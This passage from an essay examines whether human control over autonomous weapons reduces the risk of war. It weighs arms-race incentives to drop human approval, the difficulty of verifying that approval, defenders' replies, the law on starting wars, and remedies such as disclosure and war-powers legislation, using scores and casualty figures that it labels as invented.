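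Human control is therefore more useful for preventing escalation than for preventing a decision to start a war. Someone who can delay retaliation, or decide that a lost machine is not worth a fight, may stop a small clash from growing.

### Why rivals may loosen the control they promised

Competition between states could weaken even this benefit. If a person needs several seconds to veto a strike, an enemy whose weapons allow no time for a veto may fire first. Each side may then drop human approval because it expects the other to do so. The table gives invented scores for how well one state does, where higher is better.

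| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops human approval |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| State drops human approval | 4 | 2 |

The state does better by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and end up with 2 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had kept it.

This result depends on assigning a value of 4 to dropping approval alone. An army whose weapons attack without approval may start a clash that its government did not want, or shoot down its own aircraft, as Patriot crews did in one case with approval and in another without it. If these dangers reduce that value to 2.5, each state does best to keep approval as long as its rival does. A promise to keep approval could then hold, but only if each side had good reason to believe the other.

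Such trust is difficult because outsiders cannot easily observe whether a human approved an attack. A software change could let a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval attack without it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous their weapons are. A state that suspects its rival of breaking the agreement may loosen its own rules, even if the rival has complied.

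The pressure to let weapons act alone is probably greatest where waiting for a person is the biggest disadvantage, such as in missile defence, under radio jamming and underwater. Sea water blocks radio signals, so navies have a strong reason to let uncrewed submarines act alone. The pressure is much weaker for attacks on fixed buildings, which leave time for review.

Competition can also reduce testing. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races between developers create pressure to deploy AI systems in general without adequate testing. If this happened with weapons, commanders would lack the error rates they need to set limits before launch.

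The public may not resist this pressure. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but found that they supported it more. The researchers suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about the dangers of these weapons could increase demand for them, especially when a rival already has them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept a version of this reasoning, conceding that other states might need fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent if an aggressive power developed fully autonomous forces that nothing else could counter. They consider this outcome far from guaranteed and deny that their argument about the risk of war depends on it. But the concession shows how hard it would be for states to keep a promise of human control if one major power refused to make it.

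### Every weapon that protects its user

Defenders reply that armies have always tried to kill from a safer distance. Artillery, bombers and cruise missiles all reduced the danger to the people who used them. In 1999 NATO fought its war over Kosovo without ground troops, hoping to lose none of its own people. If making war safer for one's own soldiers is a reason to reject autonomous weapons, it seems to be a reason to reject body armour too.

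In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, support was similar for drones and crewed aircraft, which strengthens this reply. American pilots face so little danger from enemies with weak air defences that taking the pilots out of the aircraft hardly changes the public's expectations.

But aircraft cannot occupy a city. Any difference the experiments found was between drones and ground troops, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that machines will replace ground troops. A robotic army that could seize and hold territory would make invasion easier in a way that drones have not. No army has one yet, so the existing evidence can neither confirm nor rule out this fear.

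The reply also has a moral side. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, argues that armed forces must protect their personnel as far as possible. A rule that kept soldiers on the battlefield to make war more painful would use the danger to them to restrain their own government. Supporters of such a rule would need good evidence that it prevented wars, and the survey results do not provide it.

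### The separate law on starting wars

A lawyer might answer that this objection belongs to another body of law. The United Nations Charter governs when a state may use force, and generally allows it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. International humanitarian law, by contrast, binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. An invasion by robots is as illegal as one by soldiers, so a rule about the weapons may seem unnecessary.

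The distinction explains why the GGE's talks on human control do not address the risk of war, and why a weapon can meet every standard of control and still be used in an illegal invasion. But it does not show that the risk is unimportant. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself, so states also rely on the expected losses from a war to deter aggressors.

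States have previously limited weapons to make war less likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Those defences would have protected people, but both governments judged that limiting them made the two countries safer.

### Whether fewer deaths per war are a gain

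Defenders can also say that saving soldiers is good in itself. Reducing the risk to soldiers makes just wars easier to fight, as well as unjust ones. The United States withdrew from Somalia after a battle in 1993 that killed 18 of its soldiers. A government that could send machines instead might continue a mission that protected civilians.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that an increase in the number of wars could outweigh the lives saved in each. The increase needed depends on whose deaths make up most of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a war between soldiers kills 2,000 of the attacker's troops and 8,000 other people. Machines reduce the attacker's deaths by 60%, to 800, so the total falls from 10,000 to 8,800. If the number of such wars rose by more than about 14%, more people would die than before.

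If the machines were also more accurate and reduced the other deaths from 8,000 to 6,000, the total would fall to 6,800, and the number of wars could rise by about 47% before the gain disappeared. Accuracy therefore matters to this objection, although it does not affect the leader's incentive to fight. Protecting the attacker's soldiers saves relatively few lives if most of the dead are on the other side.

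### Arms control and other remedies

The last reply is that arms control is the remedy for war becoming easier to start, and that human control shouldn't be expected to solve this problem. States could limit how many autonomous weapons they own or where they station them, and could disclose what the weapons can do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour disclosure, along with public reports on how armies use the weapons and access for journalists and independent observers.

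They do not think export controls on computer chips would stop the weapons from spreading. In 2023 the maker of one swarming drone listed a processor that performed 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit at the time was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. Inspectors could count large aircraft or ships more easily than they could find small processors, which also have civilian uses, but small drones would be hard to count too.

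Governments could also make war politically harder to start without putting more soldiers in danger. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. A law that required a vote whenever the armed forces attacked another country, whether or not their own people were at risk, would rule out that argument. Such a law would have no effect in states whose parliaments cannot refuse, and a parliament that expected little risk to its own forces might approve the war.
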